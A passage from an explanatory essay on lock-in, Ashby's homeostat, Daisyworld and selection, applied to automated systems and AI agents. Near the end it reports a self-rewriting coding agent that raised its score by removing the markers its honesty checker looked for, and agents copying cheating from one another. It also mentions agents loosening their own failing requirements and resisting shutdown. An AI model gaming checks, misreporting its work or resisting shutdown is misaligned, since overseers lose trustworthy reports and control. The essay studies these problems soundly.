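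Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its teachers used Remington's layout from the start. Employers then had a reason to buy machines that trained typists could use, which gave typists a reason to learn that layout. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily relearn their skill, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. The Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s never caught on, although US Navy experiments had reportedly found that retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

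In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They summarized their case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak and given 18 others more training on QWERTY, but it measured the two groups' progress differently, in a way that favoured Dvorak. August Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment. In a better-controlled government study, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on Dvorak. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill.

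*Battle of the Keys* (2021), from Jane Takes On History, also cites a 2009 laboratory study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of a market staying with an inferior product.

Puffert accepts that retraining typists wouldn't pay, but points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's explanation that QWERTY won through the teaching of touch typing. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but didn't show that any did. Kay (2011) argues in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that their own evidence contradicts them. They cite studies in which Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster, and in a market without barriers even a small advantage should win.

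*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) objects to the argument that QWERTY must be good enough because firms haven't replaced it. That argument is circular, since lock-in would also stop firms from replacing it. David also thinks that once increasing returns are present, those who believe the market chose well have to prove it. That seems too convenient for his side, because increasing returns make a bad outcome possible without making it likely.

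In the most recent challenge, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) question whether the layout was an accident. They counted how often a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain contains pairs of letters whose typebars were next to each other and therefore likely to jam. They found 146 occurrences with QWERTY and 2,358 with Dvorak. They conclude that QWERTY was a clever design and should no longer serve as the model case of path dependence. Kay had earlier found that the layout was nearly optimal for its time and had taken this as support for David.

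His earlier reading explains more. Computers have no typebars, so QWERTY's original advantage can't be why their keyboards use it, though Galbraith and Kay suggest other reasons. QWERTY is reasonable evidence that an early choice can outlast its purpose, but poor evidence that the result does much harm.

### Removing the support

Britain's small coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in. Puffert reports an estimate that replacing them with larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. After the Second World War, the government nationalized both the railways and the collieries, and the problem was soon solved.

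The wagons had survived for decades, yet when the ownership rules changed, no new arrangement arose to keep them in use. Arthur's model behaves the same way. Suppose B leads by 111, and someone invents an adapter that lets users of A and B work together. B still leads by 111, but each technology now benefits equally from all the users, so anyone new who prefers A chooses A.

Lock-in is therefore not goal pursuit. A locked-in state resists small pushes, as a marble in a bowl does, but when its support is gone, the system doesn't find another way to maintain it. A large lead can make the state very hard to change, which is easily mistaken for goal pursuit.

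Several factors may also keep a system in the same state. Computers made it almost free to change a keyboard's layout, yet few people switched to Dvorak, because typists already knew QWERTY and could already expect to find it on other people's machines. An investigator should list such factors before removing one. Otherwise, if the state persists, the investigator may mistake a factor that was already present for a new means of maintaining it.

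### When someone defends the lock-in

Companies that understand increasing returns can set out to use them. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, as saying that the company launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas". JVC shared its VHS video recorder format with several large competitors, which helped VHS get ahead of Sony's Betamax.

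A company that profits from lock-in has a reason to defend it. Apple's App Store benefits from increasing returns because more users attract more app developers, whose apps attract more users. Apple took a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases in apps and barred developers from linking to other ways to pay. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued, and in 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to allow such links.

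Apple allowed them in January 2024, but it charged a commission of up to 27% on purchases made through them and showed users a warning screen. On a $10 purchase, a developer who paid the full rate would owe Apple $2.70 instead of $3. If a payment company charged another 3%, the developer would save nothing. In April 2025, the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order.

After the court blocked one way of protecting the commission, Apple found another that produced almost the same result. This is goal pursuit by Apple, not by the feedback loop in which users and developers attract each other. That loop did not change in response to the order, and it would work just as well if Apple charged no commission. The ruling is also stronger evidence that Apple was defending its revenue than that it was trying to stop people from leaving its platform. A new chief executive might well have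 done the same, since competitive pressure can continue after the people responding to it have left.

Lock-in makes such a defence cheap. In Arthur's model, when B leads by 111, a rival has to pay slightly more than 101 units to win over a newcomer who prefers A. If the rival pays 102, B's owner can keep that newcomer by paying slightly more than 1. The owner could also respond to an adapter by changing B so that the adapter no longer works. Removing one support may end a lock-in that nobody defends, but if the owner is defending it, a regulator has to keep checking whether the outcome has changed.

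In the office, a supply contract that penalizes early cancellation can keep the waste going without further action by anyone. If the landlord pays the penalty and the supplier then offers a free boiler that uses just as much energy, the supplier is defending the waste.

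## Checking for trial-and-error reconfiguration

A locked-in state ends once its supports are gone, because nothing in the system replaces them. A system that changes its own connections whenever a problem occurs is harder to stop. Even if the changes are completely random, the system will settle into an arrangement that works, as long as the changes continue while the problem lasts and stop when it ends. The system will then look as if it had been seeking stability.

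W. Ross Ashby outlined this idea in 1940, according to Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*. He later built a machine to demonstrate it, the homeostat of 1948. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby describes the machine and proposes that living brains adapt in the same way.

### The homeostat

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sends each of the other three a current proportional to its own magnet's deviation from the centre, which pushes the receiving unit's magnet. Two settings on each connection determine the direction and strength of the push. Once the machine is on, all four magnets move one another.

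With some settings, the magnets go to the centre and return there after a push, while with others they drive one another outwards faster and faster in a runaway loop. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a stepping switch in its unit moves to its next position and changes the settings. The switch keeps moving, once every two or three seconds, until the magnet is back inside that limit. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, giving 390,625 combinations, and Ashby filled the positions from a published table of random numbers.

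In one run, Ashby used a single unit whose output fed back into itself. He pushed the magnet aside, and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection, so that any deviation pushed the magnet further out. It passed the limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked.

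The homeostat has two feedback loops. The fast one runs between the magnets through their current wiring. The slow one changes that wiring, but only when a magnet passes its limit. Ashby called a system with this kind of slow loop ultrastable. The quantities that must stay within limits are its essential variables, such as body temperature in an animal or the magnets' positions in the homeostat.

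An autopilot that keeps a plane level has only the fast loop. If a mechanic connects it to the wing controls backwards, it will steepen every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also steepen the roll at first, but its switches would then move until they reached a setting that levelled the plane.

### Two units in numbers

In a simplified version with two units, each unit moves every second to the average of its own last deviation and a multiple of the other's. The multiple is *a* for unit 1 and *b* for unit 2, and each can be −3, −0.5, 0.5 or 3. Without the other's influence, either unit would halve its deviation every second. Together, they settle only if *a* × *b* is between −3 and 1. The table shows *a* × *b* for each combination and whether the units settle.

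| | *b* = −3 | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = −3 | 9, runs away | 1.5, runs away | −1.5, settles | −9, growing swings |
| *a* = −0.5 | 1.5, runs away | 0.25, settles | −0.25, settles | −1.5, settles |
| *a* = 0.5 | −1.5, settles | −0.25, settles | 0.25, settles | 1.5, runs away |
| *a* = 3 | −9, growing swings | −1.5, settles | 1.5, runs away | 9, runs away |

The system settles for half of the sixteen combinations. If the experimenter sets *b* to 3 by hand and a switch picks *a* at random whenever unit 1's deviation passes 10, the switch eventually stops at *a* = −0.5, the only value for which the system settles.

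The experimenter now reverses *b* to −3. The product becomes 1.5, and deviations grow by about 11% a second, so a deviation of 1 takes about 22 seconds to pass 10. The switch starts moving again, and now the system settles only at *a* = 0.5. With four equally likely settings, the switch takes four trials on average to reach that one. The machine has compensated for one reversed connection by reversing the other, without detecting which one had changed.

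Each trial has to last long enough for a good setting to bring the units back. Switching too soon discards a good setting, while switching too late gives a bad one more time to do damage. Ashby thought living things faced the same difficulty.

### Compensation and its price

Ashby ran the same kind of test with three units connected in a ring. He reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3, which made the ring unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. Before the reversal, unit 2 had moved in the same direction as unit 1, and afterwards it moved in the opposite direction. The machine had therefore compensated by changing a different connection from the one he had reversed.

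He also tested a change he hadn't thought of when he built the machine, joining two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable until the switches found new settings that worked. When he gently removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings depended on it. Other self-adjusting systems may also become unstable when a temporary restriction ends.

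Like William James's frog, the homeostat pursues a goal, because it finds another way to the same outcome. It is bad at this, though. Ashby acknowledged that if it adapts to one environment and then to another, it has to start from scratch when the first returns. It also reacts only after a magnet has gone too far, so it can't avoid a danger that comes without warning.

### How long a random search takes

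A machine can try all 390,625 combinations, but Ashby was mainly worried about systems with many more parts. He imagined one with 1,000 variables, each with an even chance of becoming stable each second, and compared three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average time until all 1,000 are stable |
|---|---|
| All must succeed in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| Each starts after the one before has succeeded, and keeps its success | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
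| All search separately, and each keeps its success | about 11 seconds |

Ashby printed 8 minutes for the middle arrangement and half a second for the last. He seems to have multiplied by the probability where his own formulas divide by it, but the error doesn't affect his argument that a search is hopeless if one failure undoes every success, and quick if each part's success can be kept. He gave the example of a crystal, which could never form if all its molecules had to fall into place at once.

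Ashby's solution was to divide the system into partly independent subsystems. For example, a sea anemone that gets pieces of meat and meat-soaked paper on one side of its mouth learns within about ten trials to reject the paper, but the other side still accepts paper until it is trained too. Completely independent parts can't solve a problem that requires them to act together, so Ashby wanted parts that affect one another only some of the time. Di Paolo calls a system made of ultrastable subsystems multistable.

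This argument is a strong reason to doubt that a whole market, or thousands of closely connected AI agents, would find by chance a set of connections that keeps some outcome going. A small group with few outside connections is more likely to find one. The argument is weaker for a system that learns from its failures, because such a system doesn't have to search at random.

In the 1960 edition of his book, Ashby claimed more broadly that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one moves towards equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a page of notes on his work, calls this an overstatement, because some chaotic systems wander indefinitely through nearly all their possible states. An investigator therefore has to check whether a particular system is stable rather than assume it.

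### Whose goal it is

The designer of a homeostat chooses which quantities to keep within limits and where the limits are. Ashby showed how easily someone could change the machine's goal by changing only its sensor. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps a reading between 0 and 10, and the reading is (5 × temperature) − 20. The system will then hold the temperature between 4 and 6 degrees. If someone changes the sensor so that the reading is (5 × temperature) + 5, the same system will hold the temperature between −1 and 1.

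An outsider can also impose a goal by controlling when the machine passes its limits. In one experiment, Ashby moved unit 1's magnet and forced unit 3 past its limit whenever unit 2 moved in the same direction as unit 1. After two of these punishments, the machine had settings that made unit 2 move the opposite way, and it kept them.

Norbert Wiener, a co-author of the 1943 paper on purpose, greatly admired Ashby's idea of a random mechanism with no purpose that finds one by learning. But in *The Human Use of Human Beings* he also called words such as "life" and "purpose" grossly inadequate for precise scientific thinking. *Homeostat*, a short definition in Principia Cybernetica Web, likewise says only that the values the machine maintains may be interpreted as a goal.

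Di Paolo objects that Ashby never made clear what "essential" means. It is hard to see why a variable is essential if it can leave its limits without causing death. Ashby had a partial answer, which was to set the trigger for changing behaviour well inside the lethal limit, so that the organism can change before it dies. But this doesn't help with the homeostat, which isn't harmed when a magnet swings past 45 degrees.

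What matters to an organism can also differ from what triggers its adjustments. Ashby cites the case of a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain. She had leaned unconcernedly against a hot stove, and her mother found her by the smell of burning. Her skin was essential to her, but damage to it sent no signal that could change her behaviour.

*Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) takes essential variables as support for the view that organisms have purposes of their own, because the limits on those variables come from within the organism. That is reasonable for a fungus, which dies if it fails to maintain itself. The homeostat's builder sets its limits, so its goal comes from the builder too. It still has a goal in the sense that attributing one to it helps predict its behaviour, including behaviour the builder didn't foresee. By Ralph Barton Perry's standard, it comes closer to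 purpose than a thermostat does, because it changes its rule when it fails.

### Retries, detours and changed goals

Software that retries a failed request usually has no slow loop, though it can seem just as determined. In a retry storm, a burst of demand slows a server down, clients stop waiting and send their requests again, and the repeats keep the server overloaded after the burst ends. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) describes how this continues even when new demand is back below the server's capacity. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue had still not emptied 600 seconds after the load dropped. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a collection of 22 metastable failures from 11 organizations, more than half of them sustained by retries.

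AI agents can cause the same problem. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates 100 agents that all need a provider limited to 15 requests a minute. If each retried every second, they would send 6,000 requests a minute. The recommended remedy is for each agent to wait longer after each failure, by a partly random amount. A retry rule repeats the same action whatever happens, so a retry storm is a runaway loop that has reached a stable end state. If engineers cap the retries, the system does not try other ways to keep the server busy.

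Other systems do change their own connections. The software in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) has a map of the tools an agent can use. When a tool fails, the software removes it from the map and calculates the cheapest remaining route to the result. It calls a language model only when no route is left. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes systems in which a controller acts within milliseconds and a language model updates the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes.

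*ResonAct* (Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues, 2026) adds a slow loop that monitors groups of AI agents for warning signs, such as repeated calls to the same agent or a high failure rate in a tool. A sign has to appear in several checks in a row before the system acts, for much the same reason that the homeostat's switches wait. If each check independently had a 20% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.8%. A language model then examines the evidence, and the system may advise an agent to use a different tool, recover missing information or stop retrying.

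This increased the share of completed tasks by 5 to 10 percentage points in four tests, but the detector also flagged 42 to 73% of healthy runs as failing. In a homeostat, each false alarm would discard a working arrangement, but in these tests it may only add unneeded advice to an agent's instructions, which could explain why the results still improved. The version that IBM is previewing in its product detects problems but doesn't yet act on them.

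All these systems use some information about what went wrong to choose their changes, so they can recover faster than a homeostat. That also makes them harder to stop if they are maintaining something harmful.

Some recent work would let the slow loop change the goal as well. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies cybernetics to AI agents that may drift from their task over thousands of steps. A fast loop reminds the agent of its original instructions, for example every 20 to 50 steps for a programming agent. If the same requirements keep failing, a slow loop reformulates the goal or asks a person for help. The paper presents this as Ashby's ultrastability, but in Ashby's machine the limits stay fixed and only the wiring changes. An agent that can revise its limits can easily satisfy them by loosening the requirement it keeps failing, so asking a person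 is safer.

*Allostatic Control Systems* (Nguy, 2026) draws this distinction correctly and tests one way to decide when a goal should change. In a simulation, a controller changed its goal only after collecting enough recent results. Its decisions cost 1.51% more than those of an otherwise identical controller without this rule, because conditions had often changed again before the correction took effect. As a rough guide, Nguy suggests collecting evidence for at least as long as the system needs to recover from its last change, but for less time than the conditions last.

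### How a runaway loop could acquire a slow loop

Adding a slow loop to a runaway process would often end it. Suppose bordeebook, one of the two Amazon sellers, had used a program that picked a new pricing rule at random from a list whenever its price left the range from $20 to $200. If the list included "90% of the rival's price plus $5", the program could have stopped at that rule, and the price would have settled at about $49. But if every rule only multiplied the rival's price, as the original one did, the price would almost certainly have kept drifting above or below the range, and the program would have kept switching rules.

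For a slow loop to *protect* a runaway process, several conditions have to hold:

1. Some part of the system measures a quantity that leaves its limits when the runaway process stops.
2. Leaving the limits changes the system's rules or connections, and not just how hard it works.
3. At least one available change restarts the process or produces the same result in another way.
4. Each change lasts long enough to show its effect, and the changes stop once the quantity is back within its limits.
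5. The search succeeds before it runs out of time or money, or before someone turns it off.

The overheated office could meet all five. The landlord's supply contract has a minimum charge, so he might install a program to avoid paying for power that the building doesn't use. Whenever consumption falls below the minimum, the program tries a different combination of equipment. If someone corrects the two thermostats, consumption drops, and the program may turn on the heaters in the car park. The building would then keep wasting power after a repair that would otherwise have stopped it, even though the program contains no instruction to waste power.

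The first condition matters most for AI systems, because designers decide what an agent monitors. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving artificial agents internal variables, such as available energy and heat load, that they must keep within set ranges even when doing so hurts their performance on a task. This could stop an agent from wearing itself out. It might also lead the agent to resist being turned off, depending on whether a shutdown moves any of those variables out of range and what the agent can change in response.

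An investigator can test for a slow loop by disabling it. When someone reverses a connection in the homeostat, the magnets run away, and they come back only if the switches aren't locked. In software, an investigator can turn off rerouting in one of two copies of a system, break the same part in both, and see which one recovers. *MA-Mesh* (2026), which hands a failed agent's role to another agent, includes tests that shut down agents at random. If no copy is available, records can help. Trial and error leaves bursts of unrelated changes that begin when a quantity passes its limit and end when it returns, whereas planning usually leads to a suitable change in fewer attempts.

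The investigator can find out which quantity the loop protects by altering the reading it receives. If the minimum in the office contract is 100 units and someone makes the meter read 20% too high, the program will stop turning on equipment when real consumption reaches about 83 units.

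## Checking for selection among self-sustaining processes

A homeostat reaches a working arrangement by changing its own wiring, but a collection of systems can reach one without any of them changing, as long as those with a suitable arrangement last longer or leave more copies. This is selection, the process behind biological evolution. Like lock-in and trial-and-error rewiring, it can make a runaway loop much harder to stop. It can also leave behind processes that are merely durable, which are easy to confuse with such loops.

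### What selection requires

Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, quotes the three conditions for selection that biologists usually apply, which Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. The computer scientist Rudy Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, proposes broader conditions that require neither a population nor reproduction. A thing's features must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must not be fast enough to destroy earlier gains.

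The last condition, that copying is accurate enough, is easy to overlook. Suppose software copies the prompts (written instructions) that a company gives its AI agents, and the best prompt, which has 20 useful instructions, leaves two copies while an average prompt leaves one. If copying garbles each instruction 1% of the time, 82% of the copies are intact, and the intact version spreads. At 5%, only 36% are intact, so each intact prompt leaves an average of 0.72 intact copies and the best version dies out.

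George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates selection from other sources of change:

change in the average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is some trait, Δ*z* is how much it changes between an original member and its successors, and *w* is the member's number of successors divided by the average number. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors, and E is the average over the original members.

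For example, a firm runs four trading programs that each put a different percentage of their money into rising stocks. After a month, the firm drops one program and duplicates another, and a cautious manager lowers every program's percentage by 2 points.

| Program | Share in rising stocks | Successors | Share in each successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | none |
| B | 10% | 1 | 8% |
| C | 30% | 1 | 28% |
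| D | 30% | 2 | 28% |

The average of *w* × *z* is 25%, and subtracting the original average of 20% gives a covariance of 5 points, which is the selection term. The manager's cut contributes −2 points, so the average rises from 20% to 23%.

Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, stresses that the equation is a mathematical identity with no empirical content, so it holds whatever the reason for the differences in *w*. If the firm had picked one program to drop and another to duplicate at random, it would have got the same 5 points one time in three. Testing whether the programs spread *because of* their effects requires changing the effects and seeing whether the copying changes too. Prompts also differ in kind rather than amount. For such cases, Mann, in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation that tracks the shares of different types.

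### Purposes as selected effects

Some philosophers use selection to explain what a purpose is. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. In 1984 Ruth Millikan tied this more closely to copying. On her account, a thing has a purpose if it descends from earlier things with an effect that helps explain why they were copied.

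The difference matters for faults that sustain themselves. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the fumes before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's definition seems to make releasing gas its function. Millikan's doesn't, because the leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks. Her answer is also more useful to a repairer. The leak resists repair in a way, but if someone in a gas mask tapes it up, no second leak opens to replace it.

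A process can also have effects that aren't the reason it was selected. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) gives the example of a bird of paradise whose courtship dance attracts both mates and predators. The dance evolved because it attracts mates and in spite of attracting predators. If the firm's trend-following programs make prices swing, that may likewise not be why the firm copies them. To check, someone could offer the firm a program that earns the same profit without the swings. If the firm copies that program just as readily, it was selecting for profit, and the swings were a by-product.

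A by-product of selection at one level can still be useful at another. Hermida and Okasha imagine animals that evolve to leave their birthplace because this reduces inbreeding. Their species spreads over a wider area, and if widespread species go extinct less often, selection among species may favour a wide range. By contrast, if grey squirrels drive red ones to extinction because each grey squirrel finds food more efficiently, the grey species' survival only reflects selection among individuals. Similarly, if a trading firm fails because its programs lost money, its failure is not evidence of selection for any feature of the firm as a whole.

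Something can also have a purpose in Millikan's sense without pursuing a goal. A moth's dark wings may have the purpose of hiding it on dark tree trunks, but they stay dark if it lands on a pale trunk.

### A planet that keeps its temperature

The longest-running argument about whether selection can produce regulation without a regulator is about the Earth. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things keep the planet fit for life. The sun has brightened considerably since life began (Bourrat cites estimates of 30 to 70%), yet the Earth has stayed habitable. Critics replied that organisms would need foresight to keep it habitable.

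Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, answered with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet with only two kinds of plant. Black daisies reflect 25% of the sunlight that reaches them, white daisies 75% and bare ground 50%. Both kinds grow at a rate of

1 − 0.003265 × (22.5 − *T*)²

where *T* is the temperature of their own patch in degrees Celsius. Growth is fastest at 22.5 degrees and stops at 5 and at 40. New daisies need bare ground, so the growth rate is multiplied by the share of the planet that is bare, while daisies die at a constant rate of 0.3.

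Black patches absorb more light, and in the model they are always 10 degrees warmer than white ones. For both kinds to hold steady, they must grow equally fast, because they share the same bare ground and die at the same rate. The growth curve is symmetrical, so with a 10-degree difference their growth rates match only when the black patches are at 27.5 degrees and the white ones at 17.5.

If the sun brightens and warms every patch by 2 degrees, the black daisies, which were already too warm, see their growth rate fall from 0.92 to 0.84. The white daisies had been too cool, so their growth rate rises from 0.92 to 0.97. White daisies spread as black ones decline, and the planet reflects more light until the patches return to their old temperatures. Solving the model's equations at three levels of sunlight gives these steady states.

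| Sunlight (standard = 1) | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet with daisies | Planet without life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 55% of the ground | 12% | 24.6 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 1.0 | 27% | 40% | 21.9 °C | 26.9 °C |
| 1.2 | 10% | 58% | 20.1 °C | 40.9 °C |

The planet gets slightly cooler as the sun brightens, because the patches keep their temperatures while the cooler white ones cover more of the ground. *Daisyworld*, a review of work on the model by Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008), reports that the two kinds coexist at sunlight levels from 0.75 to 1.38. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 to 52 degrees.

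No part of Daisyworld measures the planet's temperature or compares it with a target. But continuing selection between black and white daisies offsets a disturbance while it lasts, like a thermostat and unlike a marble in a bowl.

### How much of the result was built in

In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) report Doolittle's complaint that the regulation in Daisyworld is "baked in". Some of it plainly is, since the 22.5 degrees comes from a growth curve that the modellers chose. Daisies of the same colour as the ground have no effect on the temperature.

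Watson and Lovelock tested one assumption themselves by putting white clouds over the black daisies, so that these cooled the planet while staying warmer than their surroundings. The white daisies died out because they no longer had any advantage, but the black ones still steadied the temperature. Watson and Lovelock attributed this to the peak in the growth curve. Daisies that cool or warm the planet eventually make it too cold or too hot for themselves, which limits their spread. The model therefore keeps some daisies alive more reliably than it holds any particular temperature. Rudy Arthur notes that with only black daisies, the temperature can settle well above the one at which they grow best.

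Two other assumptions are harder to defend as a description of the Earth. In the model, a white daisy cools both its own patch and the planet, so whatever helps the daisy also corrects the climate. Wood and colleagues call this a special case that isn't common in nature. *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) adds that the model explains how regulation persists, but not why life with such convenient properties would arise.

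The daisies also can't change their preferred temperature. Lenton and colleagues describe what happens without that restriction in the Flask model, which simulates a container of microbes that mutate and compete. When the microbes share no fixed preference, "rebels" can appear that thrive on an unused resource while making conditions worse for the rest, and the population crashes or sometimes dies out. Regulation can emerge when all the microbes share a fixed preference. However, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that letting the organisms adapt could widen the range of conditions in which life on Daisyworld survives. Adaptation can therefore help life persist even where it weakens regulation around a single temperature.

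Arthur and Wilkinson reply to Doolittle that Watson and Lovelock offered Daisyworld only as a parable, to show that such regulation was possible. They point to later models such as the Flask, in which microbes come to recycle one another's waste although no rule requires it. These models answer the charge that modellers always build in the result, but they don't show how often real organisms meet the conditions under which regulation appears.

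### One planet and no offspring

Doolittle and Richard Dawkins made the main evolutionary objection to Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis in the early 1980s. The Earth doesn't compete with other planets or reproduce, so there is no population in which well-regulated planets could have outcompeted badly regulated ones. Selection does act on organisms, but it favours traits that help the organism itself, including traits that let it benefit from a good climate without contributing to it.

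Price's equation makes the objection exact. A single planet has no variation, so the covariance is zero, and every change in its climate falls under the second term. But Bourrat points out that the same change can appear as covariance when the planet is divided into regions. Suppose a planet has four equal regions, one fully white and three black, with an average reflectivity of 0.25. If the white region doubles in size, one black region disappears and the other two stay the same, the average rises to 0.5. The covariance across the regions is 0.25, which accounts for all of the change.

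Selection among the planet's parts can thus give the planet a feature even though the planet itself was never selected, as happens in Daisyworld. The feature need not be good for the whole, and Bourrat adds that shifts in different regions can cancel out. He thinks freeloaders are usually a limited threat, because they ruin their own region first and healthier neighbours then take it over. This defence is weaker when the damage spreads around the planet before it hurts those who cause it.

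### Selection by survival and by repetition

Doolittle later changed his mind about whether evolutionary theory could accommodate Gaia. He now argues that differences in survival are enough for selection, even without reproduction. For example, half of 1,000 living planets might have a stabilizing feature and a 90% chance of surviving each billion years, while the others have a 50% chance. After 4 billion years, about 328 planets with the feature and 31 without it would remain. Someone living on a surviving planet should therefore put the odds that it has the feature at roughly ten to one.

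This process is only a sieve, though, because the feature becomes common only as other planets die, and the filtering doesn't improve it. Arthur compares such cases to gravel falling through finer and finer grids, where the last grid alone would have given the same result. Survival can produce something more elaborate only if the survivors keep changing, so that new stabilizing features can add to old ones.

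The bet also relies on the other planets. Doolittle responds by looking for competitors on the early Earth. All known life descends from one ancestral population, which must have had rivals whose descendants died out. The surviving line may have won partly through features of the whole group, such as its members' ability to exchange genes. Hermida and Okasha accept this possibility but object that those rivals disappeared long before most of the planetary regulation at issue existed.

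Lenton and his co-authors describe sequential selection, which relies on repetition over time instead of a population. In their account, which borrows from Ashby's random search, life sometimes damages its environment so badly that most of it dies. The survivors start again with a new arrangement, and this repeats until one is stable. Suppose only one arrangement in ten is stable, but stable ones last 500 million years and the others 10 million. The planet then spends 85% of its time in stable arrangements because the others end quickly. If each collapse has a 5% chance of killing all life, about 69% of planets reach a stable arrangement before life dies out. In one of the models they review, life typically regained stability 10 to 30 times before a final extinction.

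Lenton and colleagues note that sequential selection stops once it finds a mechanism that is good enough, whereas natural selection can go on refining one. They suggest that selection by survival might then accumulate such good-enough mechanisms. Other researchers have proposed that each restart draws on a more varied stock of organisms than the last, which would let later arrangements build on earlier ones.

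Another proposal is that selection acts on chemical cycles, such as the nitrogen cycle. Different microbes can carry out the same step, so a cycle may outlast all the species in it, and several versions may compete for the same nitrogen. *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects* (Boyle, Moody and colleagues, 2025) simulates this kind of competition. The competing versions supply the missing population, but Hermida and Okasha point out that it is often hard to tell whether two cycles are rivals or parts of one larger cycle.

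### What critics still reject

The two sides now agree on more than they did in the 1980s. Hermida and Okasha accept that selection can work without reproduction or direct competition, and that a by-product of selection among organisms can acquire a function at a higher level. But they still argue that selection requires a population. In their example, a class of schoolchildren might all be musical because each child had years of training, or because the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The exam, like selection, explains why the class contains these children and not others, while training explains how the same children changed. Sequential selection explains how one Earth changed through repeated collapses, so Hermida and Okasha classify it with training rather than selection.

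Their other objection matters more for judging automated systems. When a single planet with a stabilizing feature survives, we can't tell whether it survived because of the feature or by luck, just as we can't tell from one toss whether a coin is biased. We also could never have found ourselves on a planet that failed, so our own survival is weak evidence of a stabilizing mechanism.

Arthur and Wilkinson think the argument over the word "Darwinian" is a distraction. To them, Gaia has to be consistent with evolution, as it does with chemistry, but needn't be derived from evolution. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* (Boyle, 2025) leaves three options open: the hypothesis is probably wrong, life stabilizes the planet for reasons unrelated to natural selection, or the hypothesis is incomplete until someone explains how natural selection would favour habitability.

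Arthur and Wilkinson are right that the label matters little to someone who wants to know how a system will respond to interference. Daisyworld would compensate for a brighter sun whatever we called it. But the coin objection still applies. A process that has lasted for years in a market or a company's software may have no feature that protects it.

### Strategies, workflows and prompts

Automated systems are easier to study than planets, because there are many of them and people can copy, alter and rerun them.

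| | What varies | How it lasts or spreads | The effect that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading strategies | rules for buying and selling | investors keep money in them, rivals imitate them | profit |
| Agent workflows | the order of steps, the tools, the checks | teams save and reuse templates | finished tasks, or a test score |
| Prompts | wording and examples | people and programs reuse the text | ratings from users or a scoring program |

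In each row, what spreads depends only on the effect that somebody measures. If a scoring program rewards agents for sounding certain, prompts that make them sound certain will spread, whatever the people who wrote them intended.

The clearest recent evidence comes from systems that people designed to use selection. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, a coding agent rewrites its own program. The system tests each new version, stores the working ones, and is more likely to pick high scorers for further changes. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems it solved on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, rose from 20% to 50%. The researchers also used this method to try to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool. The method selected for high scores, which agents could get without reporting honestly, and one version raised its score by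 removing the markers that the checker looked for.

Vaid's experiments with cheating agents come closer to undesigned selection, since his agents varied and copied from one another. But the cheating spread mostly by contagion, with only a little selection. Most of the copying continued even when the record showed that the cheat had failed an audit, so it didn't depend on success. Inheritance was also weak, because the habit largely disappeared when a new agent took over.

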